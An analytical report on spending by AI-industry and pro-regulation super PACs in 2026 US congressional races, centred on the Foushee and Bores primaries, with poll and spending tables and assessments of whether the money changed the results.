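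Voting patterns are some evidence against this reading. The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) reports that Foushee did far better than Allam among early and postal voters. Early voting opened in mid-February, so some of those people voted before the committee had bought any advertisements. But older people tend to vote early, and Foushee, who is 69, may have had more of their support than her 32-year-old opponent.

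Because the margin was 1,172 votes, almost any factor can also look decisive. Article One's $600,000 would account for the whole margin if every $512 added one vote to it. Allam's supporters could equally say that one more week of advertising from American Priorities would have won her the seat.

### Did it nearly cost her the seat?

Foushee's lead over Allam fell from nine points in 2022 to one point in 2026. Between the two races, Foushee gained an unpopular backer. Allam led among people who voted in person in Wake County, the site of the proposed data centre near Apex. In a statewide Elon University poll that March, 44% of respondents opposed a data centre in their own community and 24% supported one. Allam repeatedly linked the data centre to the AI money, so some voters very likely did too.

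But redistricting explains most of the fall in Foushee's lead. Ballotpedia quotes an estimate that about 22% of her 2022 votes came from areas no longer in the district, compared with about 5% of Allam's. Without those areas, Foushee's 40,806 votes in 2022 would have been about 31,800, and Allam's 32,731 would have been about 31,100. The two were therefore nearly tied in the part of the district that remained, before Anthropic had given any money. The share of outside money supporting Foushee also fell, from about 90% in 2022 to 53% in 2026.

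Allam had plenty of other arguments against Foushee. She wanted to abolish the immigration enforcement agency ICE, while Foushee wanted to defund it. NPR's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary* (2026) also describes long-running disputes over Israel and a general demand for younger leaders. If Jobs and Democracy PAC had stayed away, Allam could still have attacked Foushee for taking money from weapons makers, drug companies and AIPAC. The political scientist Chris Cooper told NOTUS that AI money didn't have the same bad reputation among progressives as AIPAC money. The Iran advertisement, probably the harshest attack on Foushee over the AI money, appeared after early voting ended.

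The advertisements may have won Foushee several thousand votes, and the attacks on their source may have cost her nearly as many. The result shows only the net effect, combined with the effects of a war, a new map and a late burst of spending for Allam. No one published a poll of the race. One firm surveyed the district in February about both the candidates and AI, but it hadn't released the results when Dayen wrote about it. Polling voters directly about AI money is a better way to measure the backlash than studying one close election.

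The numbers seem to favour the advertising explanation over the backlash explanation. A modest advertising effect is enough to account for 1,172 votes, and the new map explains most of what might otherwise be attributed to backlash.

### What the network got

The network helped keep an incumbent who held two useful posts on AI. The district was so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win in November. Her actions over the next few months mostly suited the network's donors.

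On 20 March the White House published a framework for national AI legislation. In *Congresswoman Foushee Blasts White House AI Framework* (2026), Foushee objected to its attempt to preempt state and local governments. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Foushee and her two co-chairs refused to support it. In their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment", but they did not mention preemption.

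Three weeks later the Science Committee approved three bills that Foushee had introduced with colleagues, according to her office's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). The one closest to the network's aims, which she wrote with Obernolte, passed 29 to 0. It would give a legal basis to the government centre that tests advanced AI models and direct it to measure their risks. As her office describes it, the bill strengthens the government's ability to test models without placing duties on the companies that make them. Another bill would set up research on measuring data centres' use of energy and water. Allam's campaign may have influenced that bill, since she said after losing that it had pushed Foushee to change.

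There is little sign that the $1.6 million changed Foushee's views. She had opposed preempting local decisions before most of the money arrived, and she criticised Anthropic while the committee was still buying advertisements for her. Help like this can reassure other legislators that the network will defend its allies, but her case offers little reassurance to those who fear an attack from Leading the Future. Foushee was in trouble over Israel, corporate donors and her age, not because she had sponsored an AI bill.

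Even if Foushee had lost the primary, she would have stayed in the House until January 2027. As a departing member, she could still have rejected the White House framework, refused the draft bill and taken her own bills through committee, though perhaps with less influence. Any benefit to the network from her victory therefore comes mostly after January 2027.

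## New York's 12th district, June 2026

The Public First network, which had no industry committee to answer in North Carolina, fought the Leading the Future network for months over one candidate in New York's 12th district, in the middle of Manhattan. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $8.15 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Committees that wanted stronger AI rules spent about $19.3 million supporting him. On 23 June, Bores lost the Democratic primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 4,303 votes.

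Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that this was the first election to draw both sides of the AI dispute into the same race. That makes the race the best test of direct matching, though an awkward one, because both leading candidates supported AI regulation and Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

### The first attacks

Representative Jerry Nadler announced in September 2025 that he would retire after more than 30 years in the House. The district is so Democratic that the primary decides the seat, and many candidates entered. On 17 November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) quotes the group's leaders as saying that his "ideological and politically motivated legislation" would "handcuff" the United States in AI. Bores says the group's donors pledged $10 million to stop him.

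Bores's allies welcomed the attention. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said the same day that the attacks would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety. Common Dreams reported Bores as saying that if the industry feared regulators who understood its business, "they are telling on themselves".

Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on an attack advertisement in December. It argued early on that state laws like the RAISE Act would hold back innovation. Its next advertisement, which cost $326,000, was about Bores's old job at the data company Palantir. According to a news report copied on Longterm Wiki, his campaign called the claims "false and defamatory" in a cease-and-desist letter, and Think Big refused to back down. Bores says he left Palantir because of its work on immigration enforcement for the first Trump administration. Leading the Future's network was attacking Bores for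 having worked at a company co-founded by one of its own smaller donors, Joe Lonsdale.

Before the advertisements began, Bores said in an interview that appears in *NY-12*, "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI", citing polls that showed the public wanted AI safety rules. The early advertisements did attack him on AI, but later ones switched to Palantir, as his reasoning suggested they would. Fairshake's advertisements avoided crypto for a similar reason.

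The attacks also gave his supporters a reason to ask for money. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Leading the Future wanted to destroy one safety-minded politician to frighten the rest. Transformer lists 56 contributions to Bores from Anthropic employees. By 3 June his campaign had raised $3.7 million, more than Lasher's $2.6 million. But Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, had raised $3.9 million and the lawyer George Conway $6.6 million, and no AI committee had attacked either of them.

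### Help arrives slowly

Public First Action supported Bores with $450,000 in February, according to *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* (2026), but the support then almost stopped. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026) puts Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending for Bores at $484,000 by 5 March, and Axios found nearly $470,000 in the committee's filing for the whole first quarter. The two figures probably differ because they count payments at different times. Think Big reported spending another $420,000 against him between 16 and 27 March, according to Transformer's list of payments.

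By about 10 March, Think Big had spent $1.95 million against Bores and pro-Bores committees had spent $602,208, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The pro-Bores committees overtook Think Big only in April or May. Guardrails Alliance (2026), one of the smaller pro-regulation groups, counted $4.16 million spent for him and $2.86 million against him in filings through May.

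The money on Bores's side rose from $5.5 million on 4 June to $19.3 million at the end, so roughly 70% of it came in the last three weeks. About half of Think Big's spending came in the same period. These shares are approximate because committees report spending after a delay. In a 10 June filing, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported that it had spent $3.9 million for Bores so far. It went on to spend about $9 million more, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) noted $1.36 million of that the day before the vote. Early voting began on 13 June, so much of the advertising came too late for some voters.

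### Did the attacks make Bores a contender?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). In Calvin's view, the backlash carried Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The Democratic strategist Liz Smith similarly told Tina Nguyen of The Verge that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies made him a target (Nguyen 2026, *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*).

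The table lists polls alongside cumulative spending. Campaigns and committees with a stake in the race commissioned the polls marked "internal". Hart, Honan, Tavern and GQR are Democratic firms, and some of their other polls may also have had an interested client. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026) is independent. The mid-June spending figures come from *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), and the final figures come from *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (AInauten, 2026).

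| Date (2026) | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores | Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | At least $0.1M | Little or none | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| 22–25 February | Up to $1.95M | About $0.5M | Leading the Future (internal) | 11% | 6% | 23% |
| 26–27 February | Up to $1.95M | About $0.5M | Public First Action (internal) | 20% | 19% | 18% |
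| 25 February–2 March | Up to $1.95M | About $0.5M | Conway's campaign (internal) | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| 9–13 March | $1.95M | $0.6M | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| 16–22 April | At least $2.4M | At least $0.6M | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| 6–9 May | Up to $2.9M | Up to $4.2M | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| 11–15 May | Up to $2.9M | Up to $4.2M | Tavern Research | 20% | 16% | 17% |
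| 12–14 May | Up to $2.9M | Up to $4.2M | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| 16–17 May | Up to $2.9M | Up to $4.2M | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| 4 June | $4.2M | $5.5M | – | – | – | – |
| 17 June | $7.6M | Over $10M | – | – | – | – |
| 23 June | $8.15M | $19.3M | Final result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% |

Bores had only 9% in the earliest poll, from February. Leading the Future had named him as a target nearly three months before, but that had not made him a front-runner by then. Schoen Cooperman ran this poll and later that month ran one for Leading the Future, so the network may have paid for the earlier one too.

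The three internal polls from late February differ too much to show when Bores rose. Public First Action's poll had him leading with 20%, while the polls from Leading the Future and Conway's campaign both had him at 11%. Each network told Transformer that its poll was a sign its advertisements were working. Conway's campaign also wanted Bores to do badly, but it had less reason to care whether AI advertising worked, so its matching result is some evidence for the lower figure.

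Comparing polls from the same firm avoids some of this trouble. Hart had Bores at 19% in March and 21% in May, which suggests most of his rise came before his supporters had spent much more than $600,000. GQR, the firm Conway's campaign had used, had Bores at 11% around the beginning of March and 26% in May. In GQR's polls, he rose while money was arriving on both sides. But Lasher rose almost as much between the same two polls, from 11% to 23%, while Schlossberg fell from 25% to 14%.

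Lasher rose from 8% in early February to 22% in Emerson's May poll, while Bores rose from 9% to 20%. No AI committee attacked Lasher, so a candidate could evidently rise that far without becoming the industry's target. But Lasher had Nadler's endorsement, which Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* (2026) dates to 9 February, the last day of the earlier poll. The attacks may have raised support for Bores the way the endorsement raised support for Lasher.

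The attacks almost certainly made Bores better known, since few assemblymen get national news coverage. It's less clear whether they won him more votes than they lost him. The polls don't show how much of his rise came before the counter-PAC money, but they show that he was already roughly level with Lasher by mid-May, before about $15 million of the $19.3 million had arrived.

### "Bought and sold"

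By June, Think Big was using an attack that depended on the counter-PACs. During a televised debate on 4 June, the broadcaster cut to commercials just before Bores could answer an attack. Three of the five commercials were about him, according to *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* (Izaguirre, 2026). Think Big's advertisement said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In the next, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that "Trump's megadonors" had designed to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of working people.

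The accusation was misleading about his record. Bores had written the RAISE Act before any of these committees existed, and Public First Action supported him because he already agreed with it. But voters could see that a few rich donors were paying for a lot of advertising for him, and the accusation became easier to believe as the spending grew. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told Brown and colleagues that his group had said from "day one" that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" would spend millions to elect Bores. That prediction was largely self-fulfilling. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, whom the same article describes as an Anthropic investor, said his spending "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation.

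Bores's Democratic rivals used the same argument. In the debate, Lasher said Bores was telling voters only half the story, because Anthropic was spending $1 million to support him and a crypto billionaire was spending $3.5 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC had already spent $3 million by then, so Lasher's figure for Anthropic was too low. Schlossberg told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the real division was over whether to "regulate the powerful and protect people, or don't".

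The corporate labels weren't quite right for either side, since the Brockmans had given their own money and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First Action, told Brown and colleagues that the nonprofit had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's $20 million arrived. "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," he said. Voters couldn't verify his account because the nonprofit doesn't publish its donors.

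Each side also accused the other of faking support. Nguyen describes a Politico investigation that found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favour of Bores, and evidence suggesting they were linked to Larsen's committee, You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* accused the industry of posing as his supporters and calling for violence, and of paying influencers without disclosing it.

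In the last full week of the campaign, Guardrails Alliance pledged to spend $250,000 on advertising for Bores. Its co-founder Shaunna Thomas said the group did not aim to match Leading the Future "dollar for dollar" or to fight it with another set of billionaires. The pledge was about 1% of the pro-Bores money, and voters who disliked the fight between billionaires were unlikely to notice that the group was taking a different approach.

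### How the totals fit together

News reports gave several totals for the race because they counted different committees on different dates. Michigan Public's figure of more than $15 million covers both sides but misses late spending because it was published the day before the vote. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico tally of around $18 million for Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives roughly $13 million because it counts only the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for the two main networks combined. Subtracting Think Big's $8.15 million leaves about $13.2 million for Public First, which is close to NOTUS's figure.

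| Spending | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network, for Bores | About $13.2M | Calculated from Sledge |
| Other committees, for Bores | About $6.1M | Remainder |
| All committees, for Bores | $19.26M | AInauten |
| Think Big, against Bores | $8.15M | AInauten |
| Both sides of the AI dispute | $27.41M | AInauten |
| Bloomberg-backed committee, for Lasher (not in the total above) | $10M | NOTUS |

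Larsen's $3.5 million made up more than half of the $6.1 million from other committees. Most of the rest probably came from Dream NYC, whose largest donor worked at Anthropic. AInauten describes all $19.26 million as coming from committees linked to Anthropic, which is too broad unless any investment in the company counts as a link.

The race accounted for about half of the independent expenditures that Public First's committees made in the 2026 elections, compared with a little over a fifth of Leading the Future's. The escalation in this race came mainly from the pro-regulation side. The industry side spent less than the $10 million it had reportedly pledged in November, so there's no sign that the counter-PACs drew it into spending more than it had planned.

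### Lasher's other advantages

On election night, Lasher led Bores by 39.1% to 35.0%. The fuller count gave Lasher 41,940 votes (38.9%) and Bores 37,637 (34.9%). Schlossberg got 10.9%, the scientist Nina Schwalbe 7.2% and Conway 6.1%. The committees supporting Bores spent about $510 for each vote he received. Those supporting Carrick Flynn in Oregon spent $945 per vote, though Flynn got only 18% of the vote.

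Factors other than AI money could explain the four-point gap. Nadler had held the seat for decades, and Lasher had once worked for him. Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg paid for most of the outside advertising that supported him. Lasher represented part of the Upper West Side, Nadler's old base, and won there comfortably. He also did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly.

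The state's labour federation, the city's teachers' union and Carolyn Maloney, a former member of Congress from the district, endorsed Bores. He did best in the district's younger neighbourhoods. The crowded field makes his loss harder to interpret, since about a quarter of voters chose someone other than Bores or Lasher, and no one knows whom they would have picked in a two-way race. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had switched to him.

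The candidates also differed little on policy. In an interview during the campaign, Bores couldn't name any disagreement with Lasher. A race like that depends on familiarity, endorsements and neighbourhood, so advertising can matter, but the result isn't a vote for or against AI regulation.

### Did the industry's threat work?

The case that it did is simple. Bores wrote an AI safety law, the industry promised to defeat him, and he lost. NOTUS counted his loss among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. Another state legislator considering an AI bill might study the polls and Bloomberg's role no more closely than senators studied Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024.

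A week before the vote, Bores wrote in an essay that a win would show other leaders that "the spending can be withstood". People who accepted his account of the race had some reason to see his defeat as a warning. His supporters had made the same argument to donors, which helped him raise money but made losing more damaging.

However, Leading the Future did not claim credit for Bores's defeat, as Fairshake had done after Brown's in 2024. Asked about Bores, Vlasto said only that his group would continue to support candidates who wanted national rules "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin thought the group didn't claim credit because it knew it had not caused the result. The group may also have had little to celebrate, because the winner had co-sponsored the same bill.

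Leading the Future spent millions against the assemblyman who was the RAISE Act's lead author but did not target another who co-sponsored it. Legislators could conclude that it's safe to vote for an AI bill but dangerous to write one. That would help the industry, since a bill can't pass unless a legislator is willing to write it.

The counter-PACs also gave the next legislator who writes an AI bill more reason to expect help, because they spent more than twice as much defending Bores as the attackers spent against him. But the help came late, and the network can't afford to give it often. Defending ten such legislators on the same scale would cost about $130 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC had only $670,390 left at the end of September, according to Transformer, although Public First Action may have had more. Leading the Future's lead committee had $31.5 million a week after Bores lost,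 enough for nearly four more attacks of the same size.

### Did the attack backfire?

The industry's spending backfired only if it left the industry worse off than ignoring Bores would have. He didn't win the seat, so the best evidence that it backfired comes from the spending's other effects. The attacks turned a local primary into a national story about AI companies and elections, and brought in millions of dollars from people like Larsen. Sledge suggests the race pushed AI committees to keep a lower profile in the autumn.

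Bores also gained the argument that Trump's donors feared him, which he made to Democrats in debates, statements and his concession speech. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told Brown and colleagues that such a liberal district was an odd place for Trump-friendly groups to invest. Juliana Stratton had used an argument similar to Bores's against crypto money in Illinois and won.

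But the counter-PACs weakened this argument. Stratton could say that a rich industry was trying to beat her, but Bores's rivals could answer that one was also trying to elect him. Without the $19.3 million, Bores would have been more clearly the underdog, though fewer voters might have heard of him. Nguyen asked before the vote whether any corporate influence might be a liability, even if it came from the "good guys" of AI. No poll measured how much this hurt him, but Lasher and Schlossberg both kept attacking his backers, which suggests that their campaigns thought it hurt him.

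### Did the two sums cancel out?

Bores's supporters outspent Think Big by $11.1 million, although AInauten's headline called the fight a draw. NOTUS pointed out that the AI money mostly ignored the other candidates. At the $200 a vote that Vavreck, Sides and Warshaw estimated for Senate general elections, an $11.1 million advantage would have produced more than 55,000 votes, more than Bores received in total. Either their estimate doesn't apply to a race like this, or money on this scale has a much smaller effect per dollar.

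Bloomberg's committee spent $10 million and Think Big spent $8.15 million, for a total of $18.15 million that helped Lasher. Outside groups spent $19.26 million for Bores, so outside spending was almost equal between the two leading candidates. The pro-regulation money may have offset Bloomberg's money as well as the industry's.

The simple contest model, based on each side's share of the spending, roughly estimates what effect each sum could have had. The figures below use what the two campaigns had raised by 3 June. They count attacks on Bores as help for Lasher and leave out the other candidates.

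| Outside money in the race | Bores's side | Lasher's side | Bores's chance in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's only | $3.7M | $12.6M | 22% |
| Bloomberg's and Think Big's | $3.7M | $20.8M | 15% |
| All of it | $22.9M | $20.8M | 52% |

In the model, Think Big's attack lowered Bores's chance of winning by seven percentage points and the reply raised it by 37. Prediction markets put his chance at 41% in June, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, somewhat below the model's figure. The model probably overstates the value of the reply, because it treats a dollar spent on the last weekend as equal to one spent in March.

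The polls suggest that late spending did little to change the race between Bores and Lasher. Bores had 91% as much support as Lasher in Emerson's May poll and 90% as many votes on election day. In between, his supporters' committees spent about $15 million and Think Big spent more than $5 million. Both men gained a great deal of support as undecided voters chose, but in nearly the same proportion. The poll's margin of error was nearly five points, so a real effect of a few points could be hidden. Bloomberg's spending could also have offset a gain that Bores would otherwise have made.

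Cancellation fits the votes best of the three readings. Bores would probably have done worse if nobody had countered the $18 million of advertising that helped his main rival. The counter-spending seems to have kept him competitive without making him the favourite, and a smaller sum might have done the same, especially if more of it had arrived in March and April. The vote count can't settle whether the industry's threat frightened other legislators.

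### The seat went to a supporter of regulation

In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat that, on protecting children, jobs and the environment, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Neither network had spent money to elect him, so he could say this without offending a backer. Rogelberg reports that he then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. He also supports a moratorium on building data centres, which goes further than either network asked.

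Leading the Future therefore spent $8.15 million and ended up with a congressman-elect who disagrees with it. If it only wanted a friendlier vote in the House, it wasted the money. The attack makes sense mainly as a warning to other people.

The same reasoning applies to the counter-PACs. Less than a week before the primary, Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way." If that was true, electing Bores would have changed few votes in Congress, and the $13.2 million could not have bought much policy directly. Bores would have brought technical knowledge and a stronger interest in writing AI bills, but a first-term member has limited power to pass them. Kovacevich thought Public First Action wanted to be able to say that it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion", but Bores lost.

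The network could have defended Bores with less money. It spent about eight times as much on him as on Valerie Foushee, who won and was already helping to lead her party's work on AI. Its spending on Bores also worked against Lasher, who shared most of its aims. Lasher has so far shown no sign of holding this against its cause, but he has no reason to be grateful to the network.

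## The other races of 2026

Together, the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent more than a third of their 2026 election money on New York's 12th district and the rest on roughly 60 other races. Both networks did well in the primaries, often by backing favourites, but badly in November's competitive races. They opposed each other in only one of these contests, a House race in Florida.

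### Texas

Texas held its primaries on 3 March, with runoffs on 26 May where no candidate had won a majority. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, had spent more there by mid-March than any other AI committee. American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober did not mention AI.

The table covers the main Texas and Illinois candidates. Most of the sums and margins come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which logs federal filings, and the Illinois sums come from Transformer.

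| Candidate | Seat | Backer | Spending for the primary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th | Leading the Future | $0.75M | Won |
| Tom Sell (R) | Texas 19th | Leading the Future | $0.58M | Won runoff, 66% to 34% |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | Public First | $1.49M | Won runoff, 58% to 42% |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Texas 9th | Public First | $0.61M, plus $0.10M against her opponent | Won runoff, 69% to 31% |
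| Colin Allred (D) | Texas 33rd | Public First | $0.40M | Won runoff, 55% to 45% |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd | Leading the Future | $1.43M | Lost |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th | Leading the Future | $1.14M | Won |

None of these candidates was a sitting member of Congress, so none had an incumbent's usual safety. But Sell won his runoff by 32 points and Mealer won hers by 38. American Mission began spending on Sell only on about 9 March, after the first round had shown that he was in contention. It's hard to believe that a few hundred thousand dollars decided either runoff, though early help may have got Mealer into hers.

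The money is more likely to have influenced Allred's race. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, spent $400,000 to support him against Representative Julie Johnson, and he won by ten points. De La Cruz's runoff was also fairly close, and Defending Our Values PAC, Public First's Republican arm, spent more on him than on any other candidate.

### Illinois, where one side withdrew

News reports disagree about whether the two networks fought each other in Illinois's 2nd district, where Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, supported Jesse Jackson Jr. On 6 March, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported about $1 million in advertising against him. Miller (2026) wrote that day in *Money, money, money, money… Money* that the AI industry was "fighting itself" in the district.

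Jackson was attending a memorial service for his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, on the same day. The Congressional Black Caucus criticised the committee for announcing its attack while the family mourned. Within two days the committee had cancelled the spending and amended every item in the filing to zero. Fortune (2026) still reported about $1 million of opposition to Jackson after the 17 March vote, but Transformer's *IL House District 02 Primary* page shows $1.43 million spent for him and nothing against him. The networks therefore did not oppose each other in Illinois, at least in reported spending.

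Jackson lost anyway, which shows that a candidate backed by an AI committee can lose a primary even when no counter-PAC opposes the committee. AI money was also a small part of that election. Outside groups spent more than $50 million on the Illinois primaries, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, and Think Big's spending on Jackson and Bean was about 5% of that.

A counter-PAC might have been expected to defend another candidate in the same race, Robert Peters, a state senator who had served on a task force on AI regulation. He finished third with 12%. In WILL's *Why did super PACs spend millions lying to Illinois voters?*, Peters said he had faced "$5 to $7 million" from three allied super PACs because of his record on crypto, AI and Palestinian rights. Crypto and pro-Israel money probably hurt him more than Think Big did, and $1 million might not have saved him. But Jobs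 and Democracy PAC had been ready to spend that much against Jackson, and it spent nothing to support Peters. This gave other legislators little reason to think the network would protect them.

### Blackburn and Ricketts

The Public First network's first advertisements supported two Republicans who were already on its side. Marsha Blackburn, a senator running for governor of Tennessee, had sponsored the 2025 amendment that killed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. The network's nonprofit, Public First Action, endorsed her and ran a six-figure issue advertisement without disclosing the exact cost. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, similarly ran "awareness campaigns" for 16 Republican state legislators in eight states and did not disclose what it spent.

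Backing Blackburn for governor was an odd choice if the aim was to win votes in Congress. A governor can sign state AI laws but has no vote on preemption, so the network was helping an ally leave the Senate, where it most needed Republicans. The endorsement makes more sense as a reward that other Republicans could see. The network had to show that it wasn't simply an arm of the Democratic Party, and Blackburn was a well-known conservative.

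Defending Our Values PAC bought $251,000 of television advertising for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska in February, long before he faced a serious opponent at the polls. He won the Republican primary in May and beat the independent Dan Osborn by 50.3% to 43.7% in November. Public First can count him as a winner but can't reasonably claim to have elected him. The committee spent about $263,000 in total on Ricketts, roughly 2% of the $13.5 million that the crypto industry spent against Osborn.

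### The primary records, sorted

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, as had 10 of the 11 backed by Public First, all but Alex Bores, according to CNBC (2026). Easy races inflate both records, as they did Fairshake's.

Independent forecasters seldom rate primaries, so deciding which were competitive takes some judgement. One reasonable test is whether the primary went to a runoff or the winner got less than half the vote. At least seven of Public First's 11 candidates were in races that met this test: Bores, Valerie Foushee, the three in Texas, John Cowan in Georgia and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, who won a four-way race with 42%. Six of the seven won. Foushee was an incumbent, but her race was the closest. Ricketts was a safe incumbent, and Transformer's editor described Kevin Hern as the strong favourite in Oklahoma's Senate race.

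That is a good record in hard primaries, and much better than Fairshake's. It looks worse in dollars, because the network spent about $5 million on the six winners combined and $15.0 million on Bores. The Bores figure comes from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* page and is nearly $2 million more than the one derived from Sledge's count.

At least ten of Leading the Future's 28 candidates started with a large advantage. Seven were House incumbents, including Valerie Hoyle of Oregon, who won her primary with 78%. Three more had Donald Trump's endorsement in Republican primaries, including Andy Barr, who won the Senate nomination in Kentucky by 64% to 28%. The network's one losing candidate, Jackson, ran for an open seat. CNBC's count covers only candidates the network supported, so it leaves out the defeat of Bores, the only candidate Leading the Future attacked in 2026.

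Public First's super PACs attacked three candidates, all Republicans. Two lost their primaries, one running against Mealer in Texas and the other against Scott Singer, a House candidate in Florida. The third was Gabe Evans, a congressman from Colorado. The network's committee totals don't include $500,000 that Public First Action gave to Abundant Future, a super PAC that spent $621,000 against Saikat Chakrabarti, a progressive running for the House in San Francisco. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, was running for the same seat.

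In Oklahoma, both networks supported Hern. Defending Our Values PAC spent $808,000 on him in the spring, and American Mission joined in June with $221,000. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows that American Mission added $253,000 in early July, after Hern had won the primary. The two networks want opposite things from him on preemption. He was likely to win without their help, so both were presumably spending to gain his goodwill, though neither can be sure it succeeded.

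### November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before the autumn. The two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, by Sledge's count. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races when he published his analysis five days before the vote. The final share was probably somewhat higher. Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, alone received about 8% of the two networks' total spending, though part of that was for her primary runoff.

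*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) covered the most competitive races the morning after the election, when some vote counts were incomplete. Five of those races are listed below, with later spending totals where trackers have updated them.

| Race | Candidate | Backer | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $5.2M | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
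| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $0.3M | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $0.3M | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $0.9M | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $0.6M | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $0.5M by March | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |

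Four of the five Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. Stan draws the same conclusion from Sataua's full tally. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its candidate lost the only general election in which the two networks opposed each other.

That race, in Florida, was the second direct contest between the networks, after New York. Public First spent $857,000 supporting Singer and another $740,000 against one of his primary opponents. Think Big spent about $310,000 supporting Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent. Singer lost by five points, although Public First spent nearly three times as much supporting him as Think Big spent on Moskowitz. Some of the money for Singer went to his primary, so the spending gap in the autumn was probably smaller. His defeat still does not support the idea that outspending the industry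 wins seats.

Public First's results also look worse than Leading the Future's if we count money instead of races. At least 60% of its super PACs' spending, nearly $16 million, supported candidates who lost, almost all of it for Bores. At least a fifth of Leading the Future's spending, about $7.7 million, supported losing candidates, most of it for Graham. That counts the $8.2 million it spent against Bores as a success. But Bores lost to another supporter of AI regulation, so that spending could just as well count as a failure, which would raise Leading the Future's unsuccessful share to about 42%.

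### South Carolina

Neither network spent more on any other general election than on Darline Graham's. American Mission first spent $374,000 on Senator Lindsey Graham, according to Citation Needed, and switched to Darline Graham in time for the Republican runoff. In mid-October, the network's data centre committee, Building the Future, began advertising for her too.

Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, wrote that the nickname might have done her little harm two years earlier, when politicians promoted data centres as economic development. Rouhandeh also thought the industry supported Graham because it was desperate to keep allies, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI.

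The industry's $5.2 million was probably too little to change the result. About 1.7 million people voted in South Carolina's 2022 election for governor, and with a similar turnout she would have lost by about 75,000 votes. The money would have won her about 26,000 votes at the $200 a vote that Vavreck, Sides and Warshaw estimated for Senate races. The industry would have had to spend about three times as much to close the gap, even if none of its advertisements had put voters off.

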